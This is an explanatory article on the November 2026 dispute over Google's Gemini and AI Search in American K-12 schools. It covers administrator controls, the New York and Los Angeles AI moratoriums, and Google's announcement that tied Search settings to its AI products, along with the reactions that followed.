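# The November 2026 protests against Google's AI in US schools

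## Google's products in American schools and where AI appears in them

On November 11, 2026, parents and educators protested outside Google offices in six American cities, including New York and Chicago, according to *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026). Eight days earlier, Google had announced that Search and its Gemini AI products would be off for K-12 students (roughly ages 5 to 18) until administrators turned them on. The protesters wanted Search without AI, but Google offered schools only Search with AI-written answers or no Google Search at all, according to *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026).

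American students can encounter Google's AI in five main places: the Gemini chatbot app, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Before November 2026, a school district, the local body that runs a city's or county's public schools, could switch off the first three but not AI Overviews or AI Mode, because those two are parts of Search. Much of the dispute is about this difference.

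### How a district uses Google

Many students do their schoolwork on a Chromebook, a low-cost laptop that runs Google's operating system and does nearly everything through Google's Chrome browser. According to *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026), American schools had spent more than $30 billion on laptops for students by 2024, and Chromebooks already made up more than half of the devices going to classrooms in 2017.

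Students sign in with a managed account, a Google account that the school creates and controls. A child may also have a personal Google account at home, but different terms apply to it. Google's *Guardian's Guide to AI in Education* tells parents that managed accounts fall under the terms of Google Workspace for Education, the package of accounts and services that a district runs for its students and staff. The package includes Docs, Drive and Google Classroom, which teachers use to set and collect work. Its core services carry no advertising, and Google promises in its *Guide to AI in Education* never to use data from school accounts to personalize ads. Search, Maps and the Play app store are outside the package, and administrators decide on each of them separately.

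It is hard to say how many American districts depend on these products today. In a November 2025 flyer, Google claimed more than 170 million users of Workspace for Education, more than 150 million of Classroom and the related Assignments tool, and 50 million students and educators on Chromebooks. These totals are worldwide, with no American share given, and the 2017 figure for devices is old. Rogelberg reports that education made up 60% of the worldwide Chromebook market in 2025, but this is not the share of schools that use Chromebooks. Eng writes that Chicago Public Schools, like many other districts, has integrated Google's technology deeply into its infrastructure.

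Administrators, usually the district's IT staff, manage Google's services from a control panel called the Admin console. They sort accounts into groups that Google calls organizational units, such as elementary students, high schoolers and teachers, and turn a service on or off for each group. A district can therefore give the Gemini app to 17-year-olds but not to 7-year-olds. A smaller unit inherits the setting of the larger one above it unless an administrator overrides that setting. The steps in Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* are typical, and a change can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone.

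Google also restricts accounts by age, and it treats every account in a primary or secondary school as belonging to someone under 18 unless an administrator marks it otherwise. Those accounts have SafeSearch, a filter for explicit results, on by default. They cannot use Search Labs, where Google tries out new search features, or any Google service that the district cannot switch on or off individually.

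### Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom

Google uses the name Gemini both for a family of AI models and for the chatbot app that runs on them. Students can ask the app to explain a topic, draft text, write a quiz or make an image. Its Guided Learning mode takes them through a problem with steps and questions instead of giving the answer. Google promotes the mode heavily in its *Launch Guide* (2026), a catalog of new education features. But students can easily leave the mode, Robbie Torney writes in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Torney leads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families.

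The Gemini app has its own switch in the Admin console. When Google opened the app to teenagers' school accounts in 2024, it kept it off until an administrator turned it on, according to the company's *Updates on how we're using AI to support students and educators*. Google later dropped the age limit for school accounts, as Neowin reported in *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers*, though some features may remain closed to under-18s. Other companies have been more restrictive. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot is off by default on school accounts, and administrators can turn it on only for students 13 and over, according to Jiang (2026) in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*. OpenAI excludes students from its free workspace for teachers, and Anthropic bars minors from its Claude chatbot. Jiang reports that this left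 Gemini as the only AI chatbot available to K-12 students of all ages through their schools.

Once the Gemini app is on, Torney notes, administrators cannot stop students from using it to talk about personal or emotional troubles. They can search conversations across the whole district afterwards with Vault, Google's archive tool, including the "temporary" chats that disappear from a student's own history.

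Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, works from documents that the user supplies. A student can load a teacher's readings on cell biology and have it turn them into a study guide, flashcards, an infographic or a podcast-style audio summary. It too has a switch separate from the chatbot's.

Gemini in Classroom puts both of these in a tab in Google Classroom, where students already find their assignments. Google (2026) described the student version in August, when it extended the tab to students under 18. The student picks a class and an assignment, and Classroom passes the title, instructions and course materials to Gemini along with the request, so that a practice quiz covers what the teacher set. A "Learn with Gemini" button also appears when the student moves the pointer over work that is due soon.

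Students see the tab only if an administrator has turned on Gemini in Classroom and at least one of the services underneath it, the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. (Classroom must also list the user as a student, which it normally would.) Turning off either Gemini in Classroom or both underlying services removes the tab, but if only Gemini in Classroom is off, the chatbot still runs on its own site. Tammy Wincup, who runs Securly, a company that provides online safety services to more than 26,000 schools, told Jiang that administrators end up playing "whack-a-mole" across the different places where Gemini appears. That is a fair complaint about the work involved, and Securly sells help with it, but a district could still turn off all three products from the console.

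### AI Overviews and AI Mode

AI Overviews are short AI-written summaries that appear above the links in Google's search results. Google's systems decide for each search whether a summary would be especially helpful, and if so they show one without the student asking, with links to pages on the subject. Google warns in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". They are available to all users in the United States, and Google confirms on its page about age settings that this includes school accounts for under-18s.

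AI Mode is a part of Search in which the user converses with an AI instead of reading a list of links. Google calls its method "query fan-out", in which the system divides a question into subtopics, searches for all of them at once and combines the results into one reply. A student who asks why the Roman Republic fell might set off separate searches on land reform, the army and Julius Caesar, and get back a single essay-like answer with some links. The student can ask follow-up questions, speak instead of typing, or upload a photo or PDF, including one of a worksheet. Google's home page has a button for AI Mode. On phones, a student can also tap "Show more" on an AI Overview and type another question, moving from an ordinary search to a chatbot without leaving Google's results.

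Google began giving AI Mode to Workspace accounts in the US in July 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says AI Mode Rolling Out To Workspace Accounts* (2025), though the announcement did not single out schools. Google's help page on age settings has no entry for AI Mode, so it doesn't show whether children's accounts have it, but two other sources indicate that they probably do. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google's AI Search poses an "unacceptable risk"* reports that Google confirmed the AI in Search is the same for all users, including those with education accounts. Google was responding to tests that Common Sense Media had run on consumer accounts. In *Feature Request*, an undated thread on a Google forum, a school administrator who had already blocked the Gemini app describes trying to restrict AI Mode for a school with child accounts. According to the administrator,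 Google's support staff said that no existing control would block the AI Mode button on the search page.

Managed accounts need the district's permission to use the Gemini app, a separate service that the district can turn off in the Admin console. Search needs no such permission, since anyone can open google.com without an account. Google generates the AI answers on its own servers as part of the search results, so the district has no separate product to withhold.

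The console does have a switch for a service called "Search and Assistant", which a parent or school board member could easily mistake for the missing control. It governs only whether students use Search *with their account*. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, users whose service is off can still search, much as if they had signed out. They lose personal results and Google saves nothing to their account, but AI Overviews still appear. For AI Mode, the only loss that Google mentions for these users is their search history. Google's *Guardian's Guide* tells parents that administrators can disable Search, which is true of the account's connection to Search but not of the search page.

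The cautious rule about services without a switch does not help either, even though children can reach AI Overviews and districts cannot turn them off. The rule applies to services, and Google classes AI Overviews as a "core" feature of Search, comparable to the fact boxes it calls knowledge panels. The company says features cannot be turned off. When Eng's outlet, Axios, asked in 2025 why there was no lasting way to opt out, a Google representative, Mara Harris, answered that people found the overviews more helpful and came back to search more often. That may well be true of adults who want a quick answer, but it does not address schools that want students to find answers themselves.

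### Partial remedies

Students and teachers can get search results without an AI response in two ways. Eng reports that typing "-ai" after a query suppresses the AI response to that query. Google points users to the Web filter, a tab they can select after searching to see only text links. Students have to choose one of these options for every search, and those who want a written answer have no reason to do so.

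Districts have somewhat more power over the browser. Chrome offers AI Mode in its address bar and in the search box on a new tab, and administrators can block this access. Google's *Managing generative AI in the browser with Chrome Enterprise* (2025) names the policy that controls it, and *Disabling Google Chrome AI Mode for Student Devices*, from the school math program ST Math, gives click-by-click instructions. Blocking it is worth doing but only removes a shortcut, because the policy applies to the browser and students will still find an AI Mode button on google.com.

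Other companies sell or give away software that changes the search page after it reaches the browser. xFanatical's *How to block AI Mode in Google Search* promotes the firm's own browser extension, which removes AI Mode from the page. xFanatical has an obvious interest in the console's shortcomings, but its description of them matches the one on Google's forum. Similar extensions hide AI Overviews, though Engadget's *How to turn off Google's AI Overviews in web searches* points out that Google still generates the text. Hiding it may be enough for a school worried about students copying answers, but does less for one that objects to sending children's questions to an AI system. Extensions also work only in browsers where the district has installed them, so they have no effect on a student's own phone.

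Blocking by web address is even less precise, because AI Overviews appear on the same page as the links and a filter that blocks the page blocks both. The one person who answered the administrator on Google's forum suggested network or browser restrictions, but acknowledged that these might interfere with ordinary searching. Before November 2026, the only way to block AI Overviews completely was to block Google Search. Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education, an organization that trains teachers to use AI, did not think schools could defend that. "What are you going to say?" she asked, as quoted by The Next Web. "That kids can't search the web?"

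## AI reaches younger students and districts push back, January to September 2026

### The April call for a pause

On April 16, 2026, 120 organizations and 142 experts from the United States and Canada called for a five-year pause on generative AI for students from pre-kindergarten through high school. Generative AI, such as Gemini and ChatGPT, produces text, images or other material on request. Fairplay, a Boston nonprofit that opposes marketing to children, led the effort. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), the signers included the law professor Zephyr Teachout, the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath and the Meta whistleblower Kelly Stonelake, along with groups as different as the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Smartphone-Free Childhood US.

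In Fairplay's position statement, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), the signers argue that children learn by working through difficulty and by dealing with other people, and that chatbots reduce both. They also complain that some schools gave students AI products without telling parents, and that some parents who tried to opt out were refused or faced retaliation. Gemini is on their list of products already in schools.

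Five years is long enough for a student to complete high school without these products. During that time, the signers want officials to check each product against five requirements and keep out any that fail. A product would have to improve learning without doing students' thinking for them, and demonstrate "absolute safety". It could not be used for cheating or in place of teachers, and it would have to adequately address concerns about privacy, civil rights and the climate. No chatbot could meet these requirements if they were taken literally, since nobody can demonstrate absolute safety and students can cheat with any tool that writes. Horvath and another signer, the teacher and author Emily Cherkin, compare AI in schools to giving children an untested drug. That is a good argument for trials before wide use, but it supports a lower safety standard than the statement's, because regulators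 approve drugs with known side effects.

Parents in New York City asked for a shorter pause. On the day of Fairplay's announcement, parents, students and elected officials rallied at City Hall and delivered a petition with nearly 2,000 signatures for a two-year moratorium, according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall* (2026). On March 24, New York City Public Schools (2026) had released AI guidance that told teachers not to use AI to decide grades but allowed them to plan lessons with it, according to Klein (2026) in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, an Education Week report.

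The American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, was also changing its position. In the summer of 2025 it had wanted a "seat at the table" with AI companies, but by May 27, 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, was calling for schools to cut back students' use of digital technology (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*). Republicans supported limits too. Republican-led Utah passed a law that stops schools from using AI to grade student work, and Klein counts seven states, led by both parties, that enacted laws on school devices and digital tools in 2026.

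### Google extends Gemini in Classroom

On June 25, Google product managers Kirtikar and Walport (2026) announced in *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* that Gemini in Classroom would be available to students of all ages. Until then, Google had turned it on automatically only for students 18 and over. The rollout began on August 10 on the web and August 17 on phones, as many students were returning from summer vacation.

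Students could use the tab to make quizzes and flashcards from a teacher's materials and to get help with math and writing assignments, Jiang reports. Google was also preparing to add "study notebooks" to school accounts. A student takes a diagnostic quiz in the notebook, and Gemini builds short lessons around their weak points.

A district's earlier choices mostly determined whether a child saw the tab. Google's August 4 notice to administrators said the Classroom setting was on by default for students of all ages but would stay off where a district had already turned it off. Students would also not see the tab if their district had given them neither the Gemini app nor Gemini Notebook.

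Some of the coverage therefore overstated the change. Google did not give the chatbot to any student whose district had withheld it, but it made the chatbot much more prominent for students who already had access. They had previously needed to go to Gemini's own site, and now found the chatbot beside their homework.

### Why schools said they were unprepared

Google responded to complaints about the timing by saying that it had announced the change in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. Administrators could turn it off, but the June announcement is a weaker defense because it gave no start date and did not mention that the tab would be on by default. The August 4 notice included both facts, six days before the rollout.

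Several administrators told the New York Times that they learned of the change only afterward, according to Torney. Jiang reports that Michael Martin, principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, found out from a news story the same summer that Ohio began requiring every district to have an AI policy. Derek Moore, chief technology officer of the Palo Alto school district in California, said of Google's AI changes in general, "It feels like we're the last to know." SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026), a blog post critical of Google, quotes him and James O'Hagan, a Wisconsin school official who thought the default should be to require permission.

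Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools normally set aside time for staff to weigh a new feature before they adopt it. This time they had to decide almost at once. More of the work was in training teachers, talking to parents and deciding what a nine-year-old should be allowed to do than in changing settings in the Admin console. Many schools had made little progress on any of this. In an NPR/Ipsos poll reported in Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), more than half of teachers said their school had given them no guidance on handling AI.

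### Google's safeguards

Google says the Classroom version is safe partly because it works from the teacher's own materials. Kirtikar and Walport say Google vetted it with "pedagogy and safety experts", whom they do not name. For the Gemini app generally, Google's *New Gemini tools for students and educators* lists stricter content rules for users under 18, consultation with child safety specialists and tests with panels of young people. Google also promises not to use chats from education accounts to improve its AI models.

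Teachers have some control over what students do with the chatbot in class. *Building AI tailored for education, with educators in the lead* (Mennuti, 2026) described a coming feature that locks students' screens to Guided Learning, so they cannot leave it to get direct answers. The lock works only during class, so a student doing homework in the evening could use the chatbot without it. It also requires Chromebooks for the teacher and every student, and a paid edition or add-on, although the free edition also included the Gemini tab.

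The safeguards did not satisfy Common Sense Media, which had tested the school version of Gemini in January and rated it "High Risk".

### New York City's moratorium

Los Angeles schools banned ChatGPT in December 2022, New York schools blocked it on their devices and networks a month later, and both districts were moving toward accepting it by the following summer, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. On September 2, 2026, both districts announced new restrictions that covered far more than one product.

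New York's moratorium covers 2-K, the city's program for two-year-olds, through 8th grade for the 2026-27 school year. It affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the system's enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). In these grades, the city bars all software in which students themselves use generative AI. It also bans companion chatbots, which offer students emotional support, in every grade.

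Much school software now has AI built in. City officials told Education Week that they would turn off the AI in roughly 38 other tools on school devices and drop any tool whose AI could not be disconnected. Klein names the reading program Amira Learning and products from the publisher HMH among those affected.

The city approved five pilot programs for no more than 50,000 high school students, which would be about a sixth of the total if the city's other figures are right. Gemini is not among the five. Each school can run the pilots in at most five classes, under a trained teacher's supervision. According to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, students use Quill, a writing and reading tool, for 15 minutes a week, and Edia, a math tool, for 20 minutes and never for homework. Every high school student must also complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its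 biases and its appropriate uses.

Under the exceptions, students with disabilities keep the assistive technology that the city is legally required to provide under their individual education plans, and English learners keep the tools they need to follow lessons. Career programs may use AI under supervision. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI, but may not use it for grading, monitoring behavior or making decisions about students.

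The city's educational reason for the moratorium is that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased and makes it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do themselves. Officials add that it can interfere with younger children's human interaction and hands-on learning. Mayor Zohran Mamdani also gave a political reason, saying that AI companies exist to make a profit, and promised families that big tech would not mine their children's data. A coalition of students, parents, educators and others will study the moratorium and the pilots and report in April 2027.

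Some critics thought the policy too lax, and others thought it too strict. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that wants more caution about AI, objected that high school students would be "guinea pigs" in the pilots and that the accompanying screen-time limits after second grade were only recommendations. Keri Rodrigues of the National Parents Union complained that the city had promised parents a voice and then presented them with a policy. Jean-Claude Brizard, a former Chicago schools chief who now runs the education technology nonprofit Digital Promise, called the moratorium a "knee-jerk reaction".

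### Los Angeles's moratorium

Los Angeles went further on paper because its restriction covers every grade. Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* reports that it bars an estimated 378,000 students from using generative AI on the district's laptops and tablets. Previously, students 13 and over could use approved tools after completing a digital citizenship course and reviewing the district's rules.

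In April the school board voted unanimously to limit screen time, according to Langreo and Prothero (2026), in *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*. The resolution required the district to write a screen-time policy, which the board approved unanimously in June. The June vote set up a committee to recommend AI rules by the following year, but did not limit AI itself. At the committee's first meeting, on September 2, senior administrators told board members that they had already put a moratorium in place on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote.

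*LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that the moratorium surprised board members, though the two whose reactions it describes did not object. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought the previous year's policy still applied. Nick Melvoin was uncomfortable that such a large step "didn't really come from the board". Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches at the podium to thank the district instead.

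The district gave fewer reasons than New York did. Its chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, called AI "an emerging technology" and said the aim was to keep teaching and learning at the center. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions cover the 2026-27 school year while the district reviews how schools use AI and what safeguards they need. Teachers may still use AI on district devices. News reports of the decision mention no student pilots or exceptions like New York's.

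The moratorium largely does not cover students' own phones and computers. The district has no policy on using AI for schoolwork on a personal device, though Dale reports that the block still applies if a student signs in to a district profile on one.

### Districts that wanted students to use AI

Other educators thought that schools should teach students to use AI, since most would use it anyway. Martin, the Ohio principal, told Jiang that almost every student at his school could already reach Gemini by phone, so being taught to use it would set students apart. Jiang reports that Gemini was off at his school, Plymouth, because teachers had not had enough training, but photographs with her article show a social studies class there using the Gemini app for the first time on August 28. The school may have turned off the Classroom tab and kept the app for supervised lessons.

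Downey Unified, a California district, makes a similar case for AI in general, saying the best preparation is to "start before change arrives". Chicago Public Schools planned its own Gemini rollout but later cancelled it. Janice Jackson, a former head of the Chicago district, told Axios that technology has real benefits for students with special needs and English learners, and that schools should not give up those benefits.

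Both sides also appeal to fairness. Brizard expects that children of better-off parents will learn to use AI at home while poor children in New York fall behind. The signers of Fairplay's statement fear that poorer schools will rely on AI tutors while richer ones keep human teachers. A district could address both worries by giving students a few supervised lessons on using AI but no AI tutoring, which is fairly close to what New York chose for most of its high school students.

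### AI inside ordinary software

A week after the two announcements, Klein (2026) wrote in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that it was very difficult for a district to ban a technology that companies were adding to so many products. Google Search was an obvious problem because New York had said it would drop tools whose AI could not be disconnected, and Google offered no way to turn off AI Overviews. However, neither the mayor's announcement nor the school system's policy page mentions Search.

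Los Angeles relied on Lightspeed, a web filter that blocks sites and apps categorized as AI tools. Such a filter can easily block a chatbot's own site, but it cannot separate AI Overviews from the search results around them. The district has since reportedly used a third-party app to block them, according to Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*

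## Google's announcement of November 3 and its partial retreat

Two months after New York and Los Angeles restricted students' use of AI, Google announced new settings for school accounts. Chris Phillips, the company's vice president and general manager for education, published the announcement at 9 a.m. Eastern time on November 3, the day of the midterm elections. By early afternoon, politicians were accusing Google of taking Search away from schools that refused AI. Google then explained that schools could refuse Gemini and keep Search, but it did not offer them Search without AI.

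### What would change, and when

*Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) named Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. According to the extracts in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026), all four would be "entirely off" for K-12 students until their school's administrators turned them on.

The change applies to the accounts that schools manage for students, not to children's personal accounts. It does not affect most of Google's school software. The educator David Ross points out in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (2026) that students keep Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive even if their district opts out of AI.

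Phillips promised schools more details "in the coming months" but set no date. Rogelberg and McNeal (2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*) both give early 2027 as the date. The November 11 protesters were therefore objecting to a plan, and students could still search as before.

Phillips's reason was that schools should control AI in their own classrooms. He wrote that Google had listened to "schools, teachers, leading researchers, and policymakers", without naming any in that passage. This explanation is believable for Gemini in Classroom, since administrators had complained throughout August that Google turned it on by default. It is weaker for Search. Common Sense Media (2026) had objected in July that schools could not remove the AI from Search, and Google responded by letting them remove Search itself.

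The new default changes some products more than others. The Gemini app was already off by default for teenagers, according to Google's *How we're working to keep students safe in the AI age*, but for Gemini in Classroom the new default reversed Google's August decision.

The change to Search is the largest. Phillips wrote that access would be "entirely" off, and he told the New York Times that students would see a notice that Search was unavailable. The new setting therefore seems to block the search page itself, unlike the existing "Search and Assistant" switch.

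It is unclear what will happen to districts that already have these products turned on. Read literally, Phillips's sentence means that all districts, even those with no objection to AI, must turn Search on again or their students will lose it in early 2027. Google may instead carry over existing choices, as it did for some districts in August. Phillips wrote that schools would get details before the rollout "so they have time to prepare", which suggests that Google expected many of them to have to act.

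### Guided Learning in Search and Classroom

In the same post, Phillips announced that Google was extending Guided Learning beyond the Gemini app. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* that it was going into Google Classroom worldwide, and Ross adds that students would find it inside their assignments. The version for Search would start as a pilot in selected US schools later in November. Google planned to collect teachers' comments and then expand the pilot to other districts over the following months.

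In Search, the feature works only when Google's systems recognize that a student wants "certain types of homework help". Search then takes the student through the topic in steps, asking questions along the way. Google's two examples are a student who pastes in a complex physics problem and one who asks for help writing a book report. For a problem about a block sliding down a ramp, which AI Mode could simply solve, Search might first ask which forces act on the block, then ask the student to draw them, and only later get to the equation.

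The Search version depends heavily on how well Google recognizes homework. A pasted physics problem is easy to identify, but a student who searches for the causes of the Dust Bowl could be writing an essay or have just watched a documentary. If the system doesn't treat the search as homework, the student presumably gets an ordinary AI answer. Students will also learn which wordings trigger the questions. Google announced the Search version before the pilot began, so it had no results from schools to show whether students learn more this way.

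*Google Ties Search in Schools to Gemini* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the technology writer Al Landes, who reported that schools would be able to choose between two versions of Search, one similar to the public version, with AI Overviews and AI chat, and one with a Guided Learning mode that runs on Gemini. Ross describes the same two settings and says that Guided Learning replaces open-ended chat in the second, but he advises schools to confirm this before they plan around it.

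If that is right, districts would for the first time have a Google setting that keeps students out of open-ended AI chat in Search. This would be an improvement for schools that mainly worry about students copying answers, but it would not satisfy districts that want no generative AI, because Guided Learning is itself generative AI. Neither Landes nor Ross says that the second setting removes AI Overviews. It probably does not, since Carrillo (2026), in *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*, reports that schools that don't want AI Overviews will lose Search altogether.

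### How the announcement became an ultimatum

Schwartz, who writes about search engines, published his article 44 minutes after Phillips's post. He reported that Google would turn Search off for schools until administrators turned it on, and quoted Google's reasons. He did not report that a school would have to accept Gemini to get Search back, and the passage he quoted from Phillips contains no such condition.

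The New York Times, which had interviewed Phillips, reported the condition. Ross saw its headline, "Google Will Turn Off Search for Schools That Reject A.I.", over breakfast. According to McNeal, Phillips told the paper that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that if a school did not allow AI, its students "will not have access to Search".

Those words have two possible meanings. If "AI" meant the AI inside Search, Phillips was saying only that schools could not have Search without AI Overviews and AI Mode. That was already true, though schools that objected would now be able to turn Search off. If "AI" meant all of Google's AI products, a district that kept the Gemini chatbot away from its students would lose Search as a punishment, even though the two had always been separate services.

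Most news organizations took the broader meaning:

- ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students at schools* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that students would lose Search unless their school system "also opts in" to AI tools.
- CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) gave "Classroom and Notebook" as examples of the tools that schools would have to enable. Google Classroom was not one of the four products, though Gemini in Classroom was.
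- AppleInsider's *If schools turn off Google's AI, Search dies with it* (2026) was the most explicit, telling readers that rejecting Gemini meant cutting students off from Search.
- TechSpot's *Google says schools that ban AI will also lose search* (2026) reported that schools would have to "fully embrace" Google's AI services.

Education Week was more cautious. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) described an "on/off" switch for AI and "hard choices" for schools. This still differs from Phillips's post, which named four products that administrators could turn on and did not mention a single switch for all of them.

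The journalists had good reason for the broader reading. Phillips had covered Search and three Gemini products in one announcement about control over AI, and then told a national newspaper that schools without AI would have no Search. A reader would need to know how the Admin console works to suspect that he meant only some of the AI.

### "More choice, not less"

Later that day, Google's news account said on X that the change gave schools "more choice, not less", and that administrators could enable Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search independently. The post's ID number, which encodes the time, corresponds to about 3:25 p.m. Eastern, nearly six and a half hours after Phillips's announcement. After this correction, the Associated Press story on ABC News, timestamped 4:07 p.m., and the CBS story, updated at 4:16, still opened with the broader condition.

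Google denied that it had changed its policy. *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that Google told the technology site Ars Technica that the post on X was only a clarification. The trade publication Government Technology reported that Google had reversed its decision. Eng wrote that Google had "partially backtracked", giving way on Gemini but still refusing to turn off AI Overviews.

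Phillips's original post is good evidence for Google's account. He listed Search separately from the Gemini products, which most naturally means that an administrator could turn on any of them without the others. Schwartz did not read the post as an ultimatum.

Phillips's comments to the New York Times are evidence on the other side. Phillips did not say whether a school could refuse Gemini and keep Search, although that was the obvious question and one sentence would have answered it. Landes also described the two versions of Search as options for schools "that choose to enable AI", as if a district would first make one decision about AI and then choose a version. That fits Jiang's single switch better than four separate ones.

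The speed of Google's response does little to help decide between these. Six and a half hours is very little time to redesign a product, but easily enough to change a plan for controls that Google was not going to release until 2027.

Google's November 3 announcement was probably both a clarification of the post, which had never made Search depend on Gemini, and a retreat from the position Phillips appeared to take in the interview. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it ever intended to build the controls that way. Government Technology called the announcement a "reversal," which is an overstatement because Google changed nothing about the AI in Search. On December 1, Merod reported that schools still had to use Google Search with AI or not at all.

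Google has explained this position poorly. When Eng asked why it would not offer schools AI-free Search, its representatives referred her to Phillips's post, which she found did not answer the question. The only explanation left is Phillips's remark that Search and AI are "deeply integrated". Ross correctly objects that this does not show that a version without generative AI is technically impossible. Google already shows results without an AI answer to anyone who adds "-ai" to a query or picks the Web filter. It could make that permanent for school accounts if it were willing to pay for some engineering and possibly for maintaining a separate version of Search.

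Outsiders have had to guess at Google's motive. José Antonio Bowen, a former college president who advises on classroom technology, told Rogelberg that Google seemed to be streamlining its products, "surely reducing internal costs". Jared Cooney Horvath, who had signed Fairplay's April statement, thought Google was trying to get as many people as possible to use AI.

### What one district could do

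A district that has turned off Gemini for all its students may still want them to use Google Search for research. After Google's clarification, such a district has four realistic options for 2027.

| District's choice | What students get | Google AI that remains | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini off, Search on | Google Search, without the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook or the Classroom tab | AI Overviews, plus AI Mode or Guided Learning | AI answers appear without students asking for them |
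| Gemini and Search off | A notice that Search is unavailable; Docs, Classroom and other websites still work | None in Search, the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook or the Classroom tab | The district must find another search engine |
| Gemini and Search on | Everything | All of it | The district gives up its restrictions |
| Gemini off, Search on, with an outside filter | Google Search with some or all of the AI hidden or blocked | Whatever the filter misses | The district depends on another company's software |

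(A district could also turn Gemini on and Search off, since Google says the two are independent, but it is hard to see why one would.)

Google's clarification made clear that a district can turn off Gemini and keep Search. This option changes little, because students will still see the AI Overviews that they saw in October. They may also have AI Mode, so a district that turns off one Google chatbot could leave another available on the search page. The Guided Learning setting would reduce that problem if it works as Landes and Ross describe.

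Until November, a district with an AI ban could say that Google was responsible for AI Overviews and that the district had no way to stop them. In 2027, an administrator will have to turn Search on, and so approve a product that everyone knows contains generative AI. This is especially awkward for New York, which promised in September to drop tools with AI it could not disconnect. Rogelberg concludes that schools with AI bans cannot give students Search at all. That is true if the ban has no exceptions, but a school board could add one for Search.

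With Search off, the district complies with its own ban, and students who try to use Google see a notice. Phillips described it as a message "from their school", so parents annoyed about losing Search may well complain to the principal before complaining to Google. Students can still open any website if they know its address or a teacher has linked to it.

They would need another way to search. Ross notes that alternatives exist, but that a district has to check each one's privacy practices, AI features, and compatibility with the school's systems. A large district has staff who can do this, but in a small one the job may go to the person who also repairs the laptops, and the district could end up replacing Google's AI answers with another company's.

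**Having both products on** takes the least work and gives students the most tools, including Guided Learning. The announcement changes little for a district that already wanted Gemini, except that it needs to confirm its settings. If the new controls work by groups of accounts, as the existing ones do, the district could give high school students both products and younger students only Search.

A district can turn on Search and use another company's software to remove the AI. Los Angeles is reportedly doing this with AI Overviews. Other districts block only some of the AI features. Amanda Kordeliski, who directs libraries and instructional technology for the schools in Norman, Oklahoma, and is president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many of her colleagues' districts had stopped students from conversing with Google's AI summaries on school devices.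 Their students may still see the summaries but cannot ask follow-up questions.

Of the four options, this one comes closest to what the protesters wanted, and a district can do it without Google's agreement. It is also the least dependable, because Google can change its search page at any time, and the filter's maker then has to catch up. A district would need to keep testing it and should not promise parents that students will never see an AI answer.

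### The first political reactions

Mayor Zohran Mamdani of New York responded before Google's clarification. Rogelberg dates Mamdani's post on X to Wednesday, November 4, but the post's ID number corresponds to just before 2 p.m. on November 3, and CBS was reporting his criticism that afternoon. Mamdani accused Google of using its "monopoly power" to push AI on the city's public schools. No corporation should be able to dictate how the city teaches its children, he wrote, and public schools did not exist to increase the profits of Big Tech.

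He had made much the same argument about profit when he announced the city's moratorium in September. This time he was also defending his own policy, since the city's schools were among those that stood to lose Search. Google's clarification addressed part of his complaint, because New York could keep the Gemini chatbot out of its elementary and middle schools without losing Search. But the city still could not turn off AI Overviews.

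Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had posted a similar charge about Google's search monopoly less than an hour before Mamdani did. Melinda Person, president of New York State United Teachers, wrote that Google "doesn't get to hold school districts hostage" to get its AI products into classrooms.

Eng reports that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called Google's policy "extortion". The word fits the policy as most newspapers first described it, with Google withdrawing a service that students used every day unless schools accepted a chatbot they had refused. It is too strong for the policy as Google clarified it, because schools can refuse the chatbot without losing anything, and those that turn Search on will get the same AI answers as before. Schools still have reason to complain, since Google could offer them ordinary search results and has chosen not to.

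## Chicago Public Schools: from a planned Gemini rollout to a block on generative AI

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) had already decided not to give students the Gemini chatbot when Google partly retreated on November 3 by announcing its new settings. The settings therefore offered the district little that was new. Its students could not use chatbots at school, but they still saw AI Overviews when they searched.

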